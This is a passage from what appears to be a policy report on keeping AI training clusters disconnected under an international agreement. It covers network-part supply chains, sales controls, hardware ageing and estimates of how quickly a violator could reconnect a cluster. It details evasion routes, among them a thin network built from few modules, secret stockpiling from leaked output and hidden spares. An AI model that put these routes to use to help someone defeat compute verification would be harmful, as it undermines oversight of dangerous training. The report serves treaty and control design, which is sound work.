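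In 2025, high-voltage switchgear often took a year or more to arrive, and large backup generators up to two years. The power shelves inside racks are ordinary electronics that several companies already make in large numbers, so a buyer could probably replace them within months.

Server memory has no comparable queue, but buyers may find none for sale. Contract prices for DRAM, the type of memory that servers use, rose by 90 to 95% in the first quarter of 2026, and TrendForce forecast a further rise of 58 to 63% in the second. *The Laser Ceiling*, from the investors' newsletter nexusfinance, cites the Taiwanese trade paper Digitimes, and says Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had reportedly sold their entire 2027 output by summer. An owner without a supply contract might therefore wait more than a year for new modules, but could still take used ones from ordinary servers.

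### What an owner could use instead

An owner in a hurry can use substitutes, the simplest of which are slower modules. About half of the 42 million modules shipped in 2025 ran at 400 gigabits. These would give the cluster half its original bandwidth if they fit the sockets and both ends of each link use the same speed. Fibre type can be an obstacle, because short-range modules often use a wider-core fibre than long-range ones. But large buyers can change designs. Lightwave's *AI scale-up raises the stakes for transceivers and CPO adoption* reports that Nvidia switched its 800-gigabit links to another type of module in 2024, when short-range lasers were scarce.

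Ordinary data centres are a second source. Cignal AI's figures imply that manufacturers shipped about 85 million modules of 400 gigabits or more between the start of 2024 and March 2026. The example cluster would need 0.4% of them. A cloud company could take modules from a few of its own data centres instead of buying them, though customers who use those data centres would lose service.

Copper cables between the accelerators and the first layer of switches would cut the number of modules to 200,000, as calculated earlier. Cables with signal-restoring chips in their plugs reach further than plain copper, but they reach only several metres, so the owner would have to place the first switches within or beside each group of racks.

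The most effective substitute is a thinner network. If each rack holds its own copy of the model, the racks only have to exchange gradients. The calculation below applies Scher and Thiergart's method to the example cluster, which has 1,389 racks with 72 links each:

1. Meta's training steps for the largest Llama 3.1 model covered about 16 million tokens each. At 10^15 useful operations per second per accelerator, the cluster would finish such a step in about 0.39 seconds.
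2. Each rack would have to send the model's 810 gigabytes of gradients in that time, or about 2,100 GB/s. An 800-gigabit link carries 100 GB/s, so the rack needs 21 links.
3. If each step covered 64 million tokens, it would last four times as long, and six links would be enough.

| Network | Links per rack | Switches | Transceiver modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 72 | 3,472 | 350,000 |
| Thin, 16 million tokens per step | 21 | 1,013 | 102,000 |
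| Very thin, 64 million tokens per step | 6 | 174 | 21,000 |

Training over the very thin network would use the training text less efficiently, because a model usually learns less per token from larger steps. The calculation also assumes that the accelerators can compute and communicate at the same time without losing speed. A real cluster would need some spare bandwidth, and a model too large for one rack would need far more. Even so, the owner could resume some large-scale training with 6% of the modules and 5% of the switches. In the tight market, the 21,000 modules would take 15 days to buy. They would weigh two or three tonnes, so one lorry could deliver them.

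A designer should therefore measure replacement time as how long a violator would take to replace enough parts to build the network with the fewest parts that can still support the forbidden run. Requiring the owner to store every part does not lengthen this time, because the violator needs to replace only a small share of them.

### The United States and China

| Part | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
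| Fast transceivers | Buys most from Chinese companies | Has the largest manufacturers |
| High-end lasers | Has leading manufacturers, but needs Chinese indium | Still imports many of the best types |
| Switch chips | Designs most of the fastest, but depends on Taiwan to make them | Makes its own, mostly slower |
| Large transformers | Imports many and waits years | Has a large industry of its own |
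| Server memory | Has Micron, and buys from South Korea | Has ChangXin, which is behind the leaders |

TrendForce estimates that Chinese companies will have about 56% of the world's contract manufacturing capacity for optical modules in 2026, according to I-Connect007. Applied to 4.2 million fast modules a month, this gives the Chinese companies about 2.35 million and everyone else about 1.85 million. If either side could direct all the output of its group, the replacement times would be:

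| Need | Chinese companies | All other companies |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster of 100,000 accelerators (350,000 modules) | 4.5 days | 6 days |
| Ten such clusters (3.5 million) | 45 days | 58 days |
| 100,000 Huawei accelerators in the CloudMatrix design (1.8 million) | 23 days | Not applicable |

The two sides differ more here than they appear to. The Chinese government has direct authority over its manufacturers' factories in China. Many of the factories in the second group are in Thailand and other countries that might refuse to help the United States break an agreement, and some are in China. Cignal AI thinks that Fabrinet, a contract manufacturer that supplies Nvidia, would need years to replace the three largest Chinese makers, because assembly and testing capacity is scarce outside China. But that estimate is for all American demand, and one cluster needs so few modules that American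 companies could probably find them in weeks.

Huawei's design partly offsets China's advantage because it needs about five times as many transceivers per accelerator as the example cluster. China's weakness is lasers. Kwon (2026), in *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'*, notes that Chinese companies still make few of the most advanced optical components. If the United States and Japan stopped exporting them, Chinese factories could use their stocks for a time and then switch to domestic lasers. According to TrendForce, the Chinese company Yuanjie already sells 100-gigabit EMLs and is preparing faster ones.

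American laser factories are themselves vulnerable to a Chinese cut-off. China refined about 69% of the world's primary indium in 2025 and has controlled exports since February of that year. AXT, an American company that makes indium phosphide wafers in China, needed Chinese permits before it could resume exporting them. Manufacturers have finished lasers and wafers in stock, so a cut-off would not stop a refit that takes weeks, but it would slow the reconnection of many clusters.

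A recent dispute shows how separating the two supply chains would hurt both the United States and China. In August 2026 Reuters reported that the FCC, the American communications regulator, was preparing to ban imports of new Chinese transceiver models. Cignal AI predicted higher prices, longer waits and slower construction of data centres, and warned that China could withhold components in return. Innolight also stood to lose, since the United States accounted for 61.7% of its revenue, according to DealStreetAsia's *China's Zhongji Innolight moves closer to HK listing*. The final rule in September left transceivers out. Neither country seems ready to give up this trade just to make clusters harder to reconnect.

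China would therefore take longest to replace the American-designed switches among the stored parts, unless the cluster can use Huawei's network instead. Which part would take the United States longest is less clear. It depends on Taiwan for switches and on factories abroad for transceivers, but American companies own large stocks of both.

### How far controls would have to go

Supply controls are less useful against open withdrawal than they first appear. If the owner can break the seals and reinstall its own parts in 30 days, as in the earlier invented example, making substitutes take eight months to buy adds no further delay. Strict controls on sales are worthwhile mainly when the parts are held abroad, or when the owner might collect substitutes in secret before withdrawing.

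Secret collection is harder to prevent. A leak of 0.1% of world output, or 4,200 modules a month, would provide enough for the very thin network in five months. Over five years it would provide about 250,000 modules, enough for most of the full network. Records covering 50 million modules a year could not reliably reveal so small a leak. This is a reason to put the strictest controls on switches, since a violator would need hundreds or thousands of these large boxes, and to keep inspecting the clusters themselves.

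Existing proposals for AI chips offer a model. Koopmanschap and Barten describe tracking every chip from the factory to a monitored site, forbidding transfers outside the system by default, and halting production at any factory that inspectors cannot track. The draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It would allow chip sales among member countries but restrict chip-making equipment more tightly, because a country might build up an industry and then leave the treaty. That precaution would come too late for transceivers, because China already has a transceiver industry.

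A workable set of controls on network parts would have four elements:

1. **Switch chips.** TSMC and the designers report every chip fast enough for a training network, and inspectors follow it into a finished switch and a declared building.
2. **Transceiver sales.** Manufacturers of modules of 400 gigabits or more record the buyer and serial number of each one. Anyone who wants more than a few thousand a year needs a licence.
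3. **Existing stocks.** Manufacturers, distributors and large cloud companies declare unused switches and transceivers. Cluster owners also declare what they have installed in their other data centres, and report large transfers.
4. **Emergency limits.** If a party leaves or blocks inspections, the others stop selling it switches, transceivers and lasers.

The second element would be difficult to run. Because of the shortage, cloud companies are going from two or three suppliers to between five and seven, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler’s CAPEX*. Inspectors would therefore have more factories and sales records to check. The controls would also be largely new, since optical interconnects face only indirect effects of American export controls and no embargo of their own, according to a summary of GII Research's *Optical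 Interconnect Supply Chain Restructuring*.

Recording sales would be cheap for ordinary users. If it cost $5 per module, the total would be $400 million a year at the early 2026 shipping rate of about 80 million modules a year. This is slightly over 1% of the market for data-centre optical components, which was then worth roughly $31 billion a year. Licensing would be a greater burden because it would delay purchases, particularly for cloud companies that need replacements quickly. The agreement could exempt small orders and let large customers draw on a pre-approved stock under inspection.

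These measures would barely affect most telecoms companies, because their long-distance networks mainly use a different kind of module, called a coherent module, made by other suppliers. The exemption should not cover every coherent module, since cloud companies use the fastest ones to connect distant data centres. Controls on lasers or indium phosphide would affect telecoms much more, because both kinds of module depend on them. The shortage is already hurting smaller buyers and suppliers. Ribbon, which sells equipment to telephone companies, had record orders for optical products in the second quarter of 2026 but could not get enough components to fill them, according to Cignal AI's *2Q26 Vendor Reports and Key Takeaways* (2026).

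Halting production of the modules would be the most secure measure but the least practical. New data centres for ordinary cloud services would have to use slower modules, and inference clusters would run short of spare parts. Even then, the tens of millions of modules already installed would remain available to a violator for years. An agreement that permits inference should therefore allow production to continue and rely on inspectors at the clusters to notice when new network parts arrive.

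## How stored hardware ages

An agreement may have to last ten years or more, and network parts sealed at the start will be old by the end, but not necessarily harmless. The disconnected cluster becomes less valuable as its hardware decays and newer hardware overtakes it. But it also becomes more dangerous as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations.

### Physical decay

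Switches and transceivers should keep for years in a cool, dry, clean warehouse, though some components deteriorate even when idle. Most of the wear comes from heat and electric current while the equipment runs.

| Part | What can go wrong in storage | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Lasers | Moisture enters packages that are not airtight | Sealed bags with a drying agent |
| Capacitors in power supplies | Some types dry out or lose their insulating layer | Cool storage, and a gradual increase in voltage at first use |
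| Fans and liquid cooling | Lubricant thickens, rubber seals harden and leftover coolant corrodes metal | Drain and dry the unit, then fit new fans and seals before use |
| Connectors | Dust and tarnish | Dust caps and cleaning |
| Memory chips that hold a switch's software | Electric charge slowly leaks away | Keep a copy of the software and reload it |

The maker may also stop updating a network switch's software while the switch is in storage. An owner who gets the parts back lawfully would then have to run an insecure network or buy a new switch. A government breaking the agreement would care much less about missing security updates.

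Staff skills fade too. Permitted data centres will still employ people who can install switches and clean fibres, so a violator could recruit them. But people who have kept a training run going across 100,000 accelerators would be harder to find after several years without such runs.

Decay alone is unlikely to make a store harmless. In the earlier example, 174 of the 3,472 switches were enough for a very thin training network. The owner could still build that network unless 95% of the switches failed in storage.

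The accelerators will probably wear out first, because they stay in the cluster and run inference. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia chips last five years on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. It chose five years as a midpoint between one failure per chip about every 2.9 years, in a cluster of 18,688 older Nvidia chips, and one about every nine years, during Meta's training of Llama 3.1. Many failures are repairable, so the chips may last longer than either rate suggests.

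If accelerators last five years on average, about 91% of a cluster's new accelerators would still work after three years and 25% after six. With a nine-year average, 98% would still work after six years. An owner planning a breach could also switch some accelerators off to preserve them.

### Falling behind newer chips

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

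Chips are also getting cheaper to buy and run for a given amount of work. Epoch AI calculates from sales data that performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. The rise has been uneven, with performance per dollar barely moving until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Energy efficiency improves by about 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At these rates, a chip bought three years from now would do 3.3 times as much work per dollar as one bought today, and 2.7 times as much per watt. For a chip bought six years from now, the figures would be 11 and 7.5 times.

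Cloud companies typically write off servers over four to six years, though the chips may work for longer. This accounting period roughly matches the pace of replacement. Epoch AI finds that older Nvidia generations usually fall below half of the total installed computing power of Nvidia chips about four years after launch.

Newer chips reduce the old cluster's commercial value much more than its danger. An old accelerator that still works performs as many operations per second as it did when new. If 100,000 of them could finish a forbidden run in 116 days at the start, they can still do so six years later.

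The fact that stored hardware falls behind newer hardware matters more if the agreement is meant to preserve a balance between rivals, because a state that reconnected an old cluster would gain little over a rival whose permitted clusters were 50 times as powerful. If the agreement instead forbids a capability because nobody can control it, the rival's larger clusters would not protect against that capability.

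### Better training methods

Algorithmic progress reduces the computing needed to reach a given level of capability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which estimated that this requirement halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold reduction each year (95% confidence interval about 1.8 to 6.3).

Other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts all stages of training and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* draws a trend line for each level of capability and averages the slopes to get its figure. Epoch AI warns that such lines are often based on only a handful of models.

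These rates may not apply to a cluster that never grows. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two changes could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023: a switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more in larger runs. In one comparison, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less computing than an older design in a run of 10^15 operations, but 26 times less in a run of 3 × 10^16. Companies made their runs larger throughout this period, so some of the gains that seemed to come from new inventions came from using a few older ones at larger scale. The evidence is limited, because the experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations and the conclusions extend to 10^23.

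A better guide for a fixed cluster is a contest to train a small language model to a set accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates that efficiency in such training rose about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026 with model size and data held constant, or about 2.2-fold a year when better data and better use of it are included. Some of the contestants' techniques probably don't work on large models, but the contest also leaves out later stages of training, where much recent progress has occurred.

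A freeze on chip production could change the rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that under a long-term limit on computing, developers might find methods that make ever better use of small runs. AI systems that do research could speed this up, while the research restrictions in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would slow it down.

If production continues and some companies are still allowed to train stronger models, the owner of an old cluster could also save compute through distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI cites an early example in which the new model kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The owner could therefore keep training models that trail the leading ones, although distillation is less help for overtaking them.

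### The same cluster after three and six years

Suppose an owner had disconnected 100,000 GB200 accelerators at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compares chips by their speed in 8-bit arithmetic. By that measure, a GB200 equals about 2.5 H100s, so the disconnected chips would equal about 250,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s by then, so the disconnected chips would be about 1.24% of the total.

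If chip production continues and the world total grows by a factor of g each year, the share after t years is:

share = 1.24% ÷ g^t

For example, if the world total grows 2.5-fold each year, it will be 15.6 times as large after three years, and the cluster's share will be 0.08%.

| Yearly growth of world computing power | Share after 3 years | Share after 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| None (production frozen) | 1.24% | 1.24% |
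| 1.5-fold | 0.37% | 0.11% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.08% | 0.005% |
| 3-fold | 0.05% | 0.002% |

The threefold rate is Epoch AI's estimate of how much the world total grew in 2025. The 2.5-fold rate is the growth in quarterly sales, but if sales keep growing steadily, the total soon grows at about the same rate. Neither rate seems likely to last six years. At 2.5-fold growth, the world would have the equivalent of 4.9 billion H100s by the end of 2031. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and data centres use about twice as much power as their chips. Even with a 40% yearly gain in efficiency, the data centres would draw around 900 gigawatts, nearly twice the average electricity consumption of the United States. The 1.5-fold row allows for a sharp slowdown.

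If production stops, the cluster does not fall behind. Its share may rise slightly, because its chips are newer than average and should fail later.

The next calculation applies with or without new chips. The intact cluster needs 116 days for a run of 10^27 operations. If training methods improve by a factor of a each year, the time needed to reach the same capability after t years is:

training time = 116 days ÷ a^t

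| Yearly improvement in methods | After 3 years | After 6 years | After 6 years, with 25% of accelerators working |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 116 days | 116 days | 15 months |
| 1.6-fold | 28 days | 7 days | 27 days |
| 2.2-fold | 11 days | 1 day | 4 days |
| 3-fold | 4 days | 4 hours | 15 hours |

Even at the lowest of the three rates, the cluster becomes more dangerous. Losing three-quarters of its accelerators would offset only part of the improvement. If reassembly takes 30 days, detection 5 and response 60, as assumed earlier, the warning margin would reach zero after about two and a half years at the 1.6-fold rate and after 13 months at the threefold rate.

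The table omits Epoch AI's tenfold-a-year guess because, over six years, it would shorten the run to an absurd ten seconds. Epoch AI similarly doubts that the rate held in the past, since it would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, and the two do not look that different as algorithms.

A stored cluster can become more dangerous even as it falls behind the leading clusters. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives yearly gains of 1.5-fold from better hardware, 2.5-fold from more spending and threefold from better algorithms. A stored cluster benefits only from the algorithms. At these rates, after three years it could do work that would have required a cluster 27 times its size when it was stored, but the leading clusters would have pulled ahead by a further factor of 53 through better hardware and more spending.

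### When the parts no longer fit

Owners will want to replace their accelerators, because old ones use more electricity for the same work. If they do, the stored switches and transceivers may be left over from a system that has since been replaced.

Replacing hardware can weaken the separation. Suppose an owner replaces its GB200 racks with a later model whose network cards need faster transceivers. To connect the new racks at full speed, the owner would have to buy new network parts regardless of what was in storage. The seals would stay intact and inspectors could report full compliance, but withholding the stored parts would no longer prevent a training run. If the new racks have more of the network built in, the owner may need even fewer external parts.

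If strict sales controls make new network parts unobtainable, the owner could get every crate back and still be unable to restore the cluster fully. A separation meant to be reversible would then be nearly permanent, without anyone having agreed to that. The owner might respond by hoarding compatible parts or leaving the agreement.

Old switches are often partly compatible with newer racks. Many new network ports can also run at older, slower speeds, and adapters can connect some types of mismatched plug. Accelerators that are twice as fast need twice the bandwidth to keep running without pauses, so in the earlier calculation for a thin network, each rack would need 42 of its 72 old links instead of 21. Inspectors should therefore test whether old switches work with the new racks before treating them as obsolete.

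The agreement should require a new separation whenever an owner replaces accelerators. The network parts that fit the new machines go into storage before the machines start running, and the old parts stay there until they are destroyed. If the owner bought the new racks without a training network, inspectors have to confirm that none arrives later.

### Rules for an ageing store

Technicians should test a few parts inside the store, during inspections that would open the crates anyway. Testing five switches a month on a small test rack would cover 360 in six years, about a tenth of the stock, which is enough to show whether the parts are deteriorating. The agreement should prohibit mass software updates and practice at unpacking the whole store, because both would shorten the time needed to reassemble the hardware. Technicians can replace fans, seals and batteries after a lawful release.

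**Replacement.** The owner may exchange a failed part for one of the same type and capacity, under the earlier rules for spares. For accelerators, the rule should preserve total computing power rather than the number of chips. By the ratings given earlier, 100,000 GB200s equal about 62,500 of the newer Vera Rubin accelerators in 16-bit arithmetic, but only about 28,600 in 8-bit. The agreement has to say which arithmetic counts, and it is safer to choose the one that allows fewer replacements.

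Each part should enter storage with a destruction date, perhaps six years after its manufacture. By then, most owners will have written it off, so compensation can be small. The accelerators it served should be destroyed at the same time, since better methods would otherwise keep making them more useful. Destruction would be easiest to agree on while production continues. If production were frozen, destruction would do more for safety, but owners would lose more because they could not replace the chips. The parties could then destroy equal amounts of computing power in yearly batches.

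**Yearly recalculation.** Once a year, the parties should recalculate how long the disconnected cluster would need for the forbidden run:

training time = (original limit ÷ a^t) ÷ (working accelerators × useful operations per second of each)

The parties could estimate the rate *a* partly by repeating a standard training task on the same few accelerators every year. This would miss secret methods and methods that help only large runs, so they should plan for a rate above the measured one. If they measured 1.6 and planned for 3, they would lose some permitted computing, but if they planned for 1.6 and the true rate was 3, they could lose their whole warning margin.

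The recalculation also has to cover groups that remain connected. One GB200 rack would need about 440 years to perform 10^27 operations, the amount used here to measure what today's methods can achieve. If methods improved 2.2-fold a year for six years, a rack could then reach the same capability in about four years. If they improved threefold a year, it could do so in about seven months. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments will have to lower limits on training compute as methods improve, and that such limits would stop working if a single consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

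## Estimating the reassembly time

An owner reconnects a cluster rack by rack, so its reassembly time is a schedule of how much of the cluster would be working by what time. The economist and nuclear strategist Schelling (2009) described nuclear capability in the same way in *A world without nuclear weapons?*. He thought it more useful to ask how many weapons a country could produce by what date than to ask whether it has the bomb. He remarked that Switzerland doesn't really have an army, but could have one tomorrow if it decided today.

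The two most important dates for a disconnected cluster are when the owner can first run the very thin network of about 21,000 transceivers described earlier and when all 350,000 transceivers are back in place.

### Adding up the steps

The work has six steps:

1. The owner obtains the parts from the store or from suppliers, whichever is quicker.
2. Lorries or aircraft bring them to the hall.
3. Technicians clean and fit each transceiver.
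4. They reconnect the fibres, which have stayed in their trays with the ends capped.
5. They test the links and repair the bad ones.
6. Engineers restart training and bring it up to full speed.

Adding the six durations gives an upper limit, because crews can work on several steps at once. If modules take 25 days to arrive and 17 days to fit, a crew that fits each delivery as it comes will finish soon after day 25, not on day 42. A better estimate is therefore:

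reassembly time ≈ wait for the first parts + longest overlapping step + final testing and restart

### How fast companies have built clusters

No operator appears to have removed and reinstalled a large cluster's network, so the nearest evidence comes from new construction. NVIDIA (2024) gives the times for Colossus, the cluster Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis. The later figures come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which covers a site in Texas, and *Colossus 2*, which covers a second site in Memphis. Epoch AI works from satellite images, permits and company statements, so its dates could be off by weeks.

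| Site | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus, 2024 | 100,000 Hopper GPUs | 122 days for the whole build, including 19 days from the first rack to the start of training |
| Abilene, first building, 2025 | About 50,000 GB200s | About 3 months from the first racks |
| Colossus 2, first cluster, 2025 | About 110,000 GB200s | Just under 8 months from clearing the land |
| Colossus 2, second cluster, 2026 | 110,000 GB300s | 5½ months after the first |
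| Abilene, last four buildings, 2026 | Equivalent of about 200,000 GB200s | Just over 5 months after the first four |

Most of these times include work on power, cooling and racks, which a disconnected cluster already has, so reconnecting one should be faster. Epoch AI normally allows 150 days between the completion of a data center's roof and its first operation, but does not give a separate figure for installing the network.

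The 19 days at Colossus are the most relevant figure, although Nvidia did not say how many GPUs were running when training began. Training at Abilene also started before the site was complete. Crusoe (2025), the campus's developer, reported early training work there by the end of September 2025, when most of the buildings were still under construction. An owner in a hurry could likewise start training on part of a cluster and add the rest later.

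New designs can take longer to get working. *Three Weeks in Batam*, by an engineer who writes as rikkisnah, describes three weeks the engineer spent in Indonesia in March 2025, helping Oracle and Nvidia staff bring up the network side of a GB200 system. A network that worked before its removal should cause fewer unexpected problems.

### Fitting, testing and restarting

There seems to be no published figure for how many transceivers a technician can clean and fit in an hour. The estimates below assume two to six minutes per transceiver.

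Some links will then fail. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) found that over ten months of 2025, optical modules and network cards caused more failures in one GPU cluster than anything else. The usual repair was to reseat the module or reset the card's software.

Finding the fault can take longer than fixing it. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) calls the search tedious on large clusters, because engineers have to run communication tests to identify the faulty card. Araujo and colleagues have largely removed this delay in their own clusters. Software on every machine helps probe each link once a millisecond, so engineers can tell at once which link is bad.

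Links also "flap", or drop out briefly and come back. Estimates of how often differ several hundredfold. Khashab and colleagues simulated a deliberately pessimistic rate of ten flaps a minute in a cluster of 64,000 machines. An industry projection in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives one flap every 48 seconds for ten million transceivers, which would be one every 23 minutes for 350,000. Newly handled optics would probably flap more often than usual at first.

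On a modern network, even the higher rate should not delay a restart much. When Araujo and colleagues started a job on 75,000 GPUs without telling the network which links were bad, packet losses became negligible within a couple of minutes. In another job, on 50,000 GPUs, a faulty transceiver in a switch slowed the job by about a quarter for a minute but did not stop it. Operators have to start large jobs slowly anyway, to avoid destabilising the power grid.

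Faulty transceivers at the accelerators are a bigger problem, since the software cannot route around them. The GB200 machines in these clusters have four network cards each. If 1% of the 100,000 modules at this end were faulty, about 4% of the machines would have at least one unusable card. The owner could leave those machines out and start with the other 96%.

New hardware also needs to run under load for a time to expose early faults. The vendor RDP gives a minimum of 72 hours, or five to seven days for large or liquid-cooled systems, with no errors in the last 48 hours. The accelerators in a disconnected cluster have been running inference all along, so only the network needs this test, and a government in a hurry could skip it.

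### A worked case

Suppose a site has 100,000 GB200 accelerators, with its switches still in their racks and all 350,000 transceivers in storage. Every figure in this table is an assumption except those in the calculated row.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first parts, from a store on site | 1 day | 2 days | 5 days |
| Wait for the first parts, from elsewhere | 3 days | 7 days | 14 days |
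| Time to clean and fit one module | 2 minutes | 4 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Technicians, each doing 7 productive hours a day | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| Time to fit all 350,000 modules (calculated) | 4 days | 17 days | 50 days |
| Final testing and repairs | 1 day | 5 days | 14 days |
| Restart of stable training | 1 day | 3 days | 7 days |

If the owner seizes the parts from a store on site, the middle estimate is 2 + 17 + 5 + 3 = 27 days, close to the 30 days invented for the earlier examples.

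If the parts are abroad and the owner buys replacements, the reassembly time depends on the market. The low estimate assumes a government takes all the output of non-Chinese manufacturers for six days. The middle estimate assumes the open market described earlier, where buying 350,000 modules takes 25 days. The high estimate assumes the tight market, where buying them takes eight months.

If the parts are abroad and sales are controlled, the low estimate assumes that the owner takes modules from its ordinary data centres instead. A further 100 technicians could remove 350,000 modules in 17 days. The middle and high estimates assume that inspectors prevent this, so the owner has to rely on leaks from world output. Collecting a full set would then take 17 months in the middle estimate, where 0.5% of output leaks, and seven years in the high estimate, where 0.1% does.

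An owner facing such a wait would build the very thin network instead. Training over it uses the text less efficiently, so we assume that a run takes 25% longer. A run of 10^27 operations takes 116 days on the full network, as calculated earlier, and would take 145 on the thin one. In the table, we assume that the violator chooses whichever route finishes first, and that others need 5 days to notice the breach and 60 to respond. All times are in days unless stated otherwise.

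| Condition | Estimate | Reassembly, full network | Reassembly, thin network | Breakout time | Warning margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store on site | Low | 7 | 3 | 123 | 58 |
| | Middle | 27 | 11 | 143 | 78 |
| | High | 76 | 29 | 174 | 109 |
| Abroad, bought anew | Low | 11 | 5 | 127 | 62 |
| | Middle | 40 | 17 | 156 | 91 |
| | High | 288 | 50 | 195 | 130 |
| Abroad, sales controlled | Low | 22 | 6 | 138 | 73 |
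| | Middle | 522 | 45 | 190 | 125 |
| | High | About 7 years | 187 | 332 | 267 |

With an intact cluster, the margin would be 36 days after allowing 20 days for others to recognise forbidden training. Storing the parts on site more than doubles this margin in the middle estimate. Moving them abroad adds only 13 days if the owner can buy replacements freely, but 47 days if sales are controlled.

Where sales are controlled, the years needed to rebuild the full network are a poor measure of the margin, because the thin network is ready long before the full one. The true margins are probably a little smaller than those in the table, since an owner could start training on the thin network and add modules during the run.

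The wait could be longer if the only modules an owner can get don't match the fibre already in the trays, because the owner would then have to lay new fibre. The table does not include that work. According to SemiAnalysis, modules for one common kind of fibre reach only about 50 metres, while those for the other reach 500 metres or more and can cost 2.5 times as much.

### What moves the answer most

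The next table starts from the middle estimate for on-site storage, where the margin is 78 days, and varies one input at a time. The ranges are again assumptions.

| Input | Range | Warning margin |
|---|---|---|
| Training time on the full network | 39 to 135 days | −6 to 97 days |
| Response time | 120 to 30 days | 18 to 108 days |
| Detection time | 30 days to 1 day | 53 to 82 days |
| Number of technicians | 400 to 100 | 69 to 92 days |
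| Time to fit one module | 2 to 6 minutes | 69 to 86 days |
| Final testing and repairs | 1 to 14 days | 74 to 87 days |

The two most important inputs, training time and response time, do not depend on the store. Training would take 39 days if methods improved threefold, or if the owner had three times as many accelerators. The response could take 120 days if governments argued for two extra months about what to do. Either change would use up more than the 27 days that reassembly provides.

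The upper figure for training time comes from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), which puts the longest sensible run at about 4.5 months. A developer who trains for longer would do better to wait and start later with cheaper chips, better methods and more money. The calculation amounts to dividing one year by the sum of the natural logarithms of the yearly growth rates:

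1 ÷ (ln 1.37 + ln 3 + ln 3.5) ≈ 0.375 years

Here 1.37 is the growth in computing per dollar, 3 is the gain from better methods, and 3.5 is the growth in spending. If an agreement froze hardware and budgets, only the methods would improve, and the limit would rise to 1 ÷ ln 3, or about 11 months. A violator with a smaller cluster might therefore accept a run lasting most of a year, which would give others more time to act.

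With a limit of 10^24 operations, breakout time would be almost all reassembly, and only the last of the nine cases in the results table would still have a positive margin. With the thin network, even the high estimate for on-site storage is 29 days, a margin of minus 36 days.

The margin also shrinks while the parties comply. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and one six months behind. Both keep adding computing power during the pause, so the time the follower would need to catch up in secret falls from 12 months at the start to less than six after two years. Under Gan's assumed costs and benefits, the agreement stops being worthwhile in month 19, when this time falls below 6.9 months. If reassembly added 27 days to the follower's time, linear interpolation between Gan's figures suggests that the agreement could last roughly four months longer.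 Gan presents the numbers as an illustration, not a forecast.

### What a prepared owner can save

Preparation could cut the reassembly time for components stored on site from 27 days to about seven. Training 400 technicians instead of 200 would reduce it to 18 days. Also labelling every fibre and packing the modules in rack order, so that each module takes two minutes instead of four, would reduce it to 14. Rehearsing the opening of the store, the tests and the restart could save another seven days.

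None of this is forbidden or easy to see. Permitted data centres need trained technicians, and honest owners label their fibres. The parties should therefore rely only on the low estimate, a margin of 58 days.

Hidden spares help the owner mainly by removing the warning, and less by shortening the work. Suppose the owner has hidden 21,000 modules near the hall. Nobody has to break a seal or place an order, and 200 technicians can fit the modules in a day. Testing takes another five days and the restart three, so the thin network is ready in nine days and the forbidden run finishes on day 154. If cameras in the hall reveal the work within five days, the margin is 89 days, compared with 125 for the middle estimate under controlled sales. If nobody is watching the hall and others notice only 20 days after training starts, the margin falls to 65 days. An owner who buys the modules secretly over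 several months gains the same advantage.

### When both sides open their stores

The scenario so far assumes that only one party breaks the agreement. In a crisis, each party may see the other open a storage site and fear being left behind, as in the race to re-alert nuclear weapons.

Suppose two rivals each have a disconnected cluster of 100,000 accelerators. One needs 27 days to reassemble its cluster and the other needs 57. Each notices within five days that the other has opened its store, and immediately opens its own. For simplicity, both rebuild the full network. The first side to open then has a lead of:

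lead = reaction time + (second side's reassembly + training time) − (first side's reassembly + training time)

A negative result means that the second side finishes first.

| Case | First side to open finishes | Second side finishes | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both need 27 days, training takes 116 | Day 143 | Day 148 | 5 days |
| Faster side opens first, training takes 116 | Day 143 | Day 178 | 35 days |
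| Slower side opens first, training takes 116 | Day 173 | Day 148 | −25 days |
| Faster side opens first, training takes 3 | Day 30 | Day 65 | 35 days |

If both sides reassemble at the same speed, opening first gains only five days, so neither has much reason to hurry. If one side is slower, it loses even if it opens first, unless it can hide its work for more than 30 days. The slower side therefore has a reason to start early in any crisis and to hide what it is doing.

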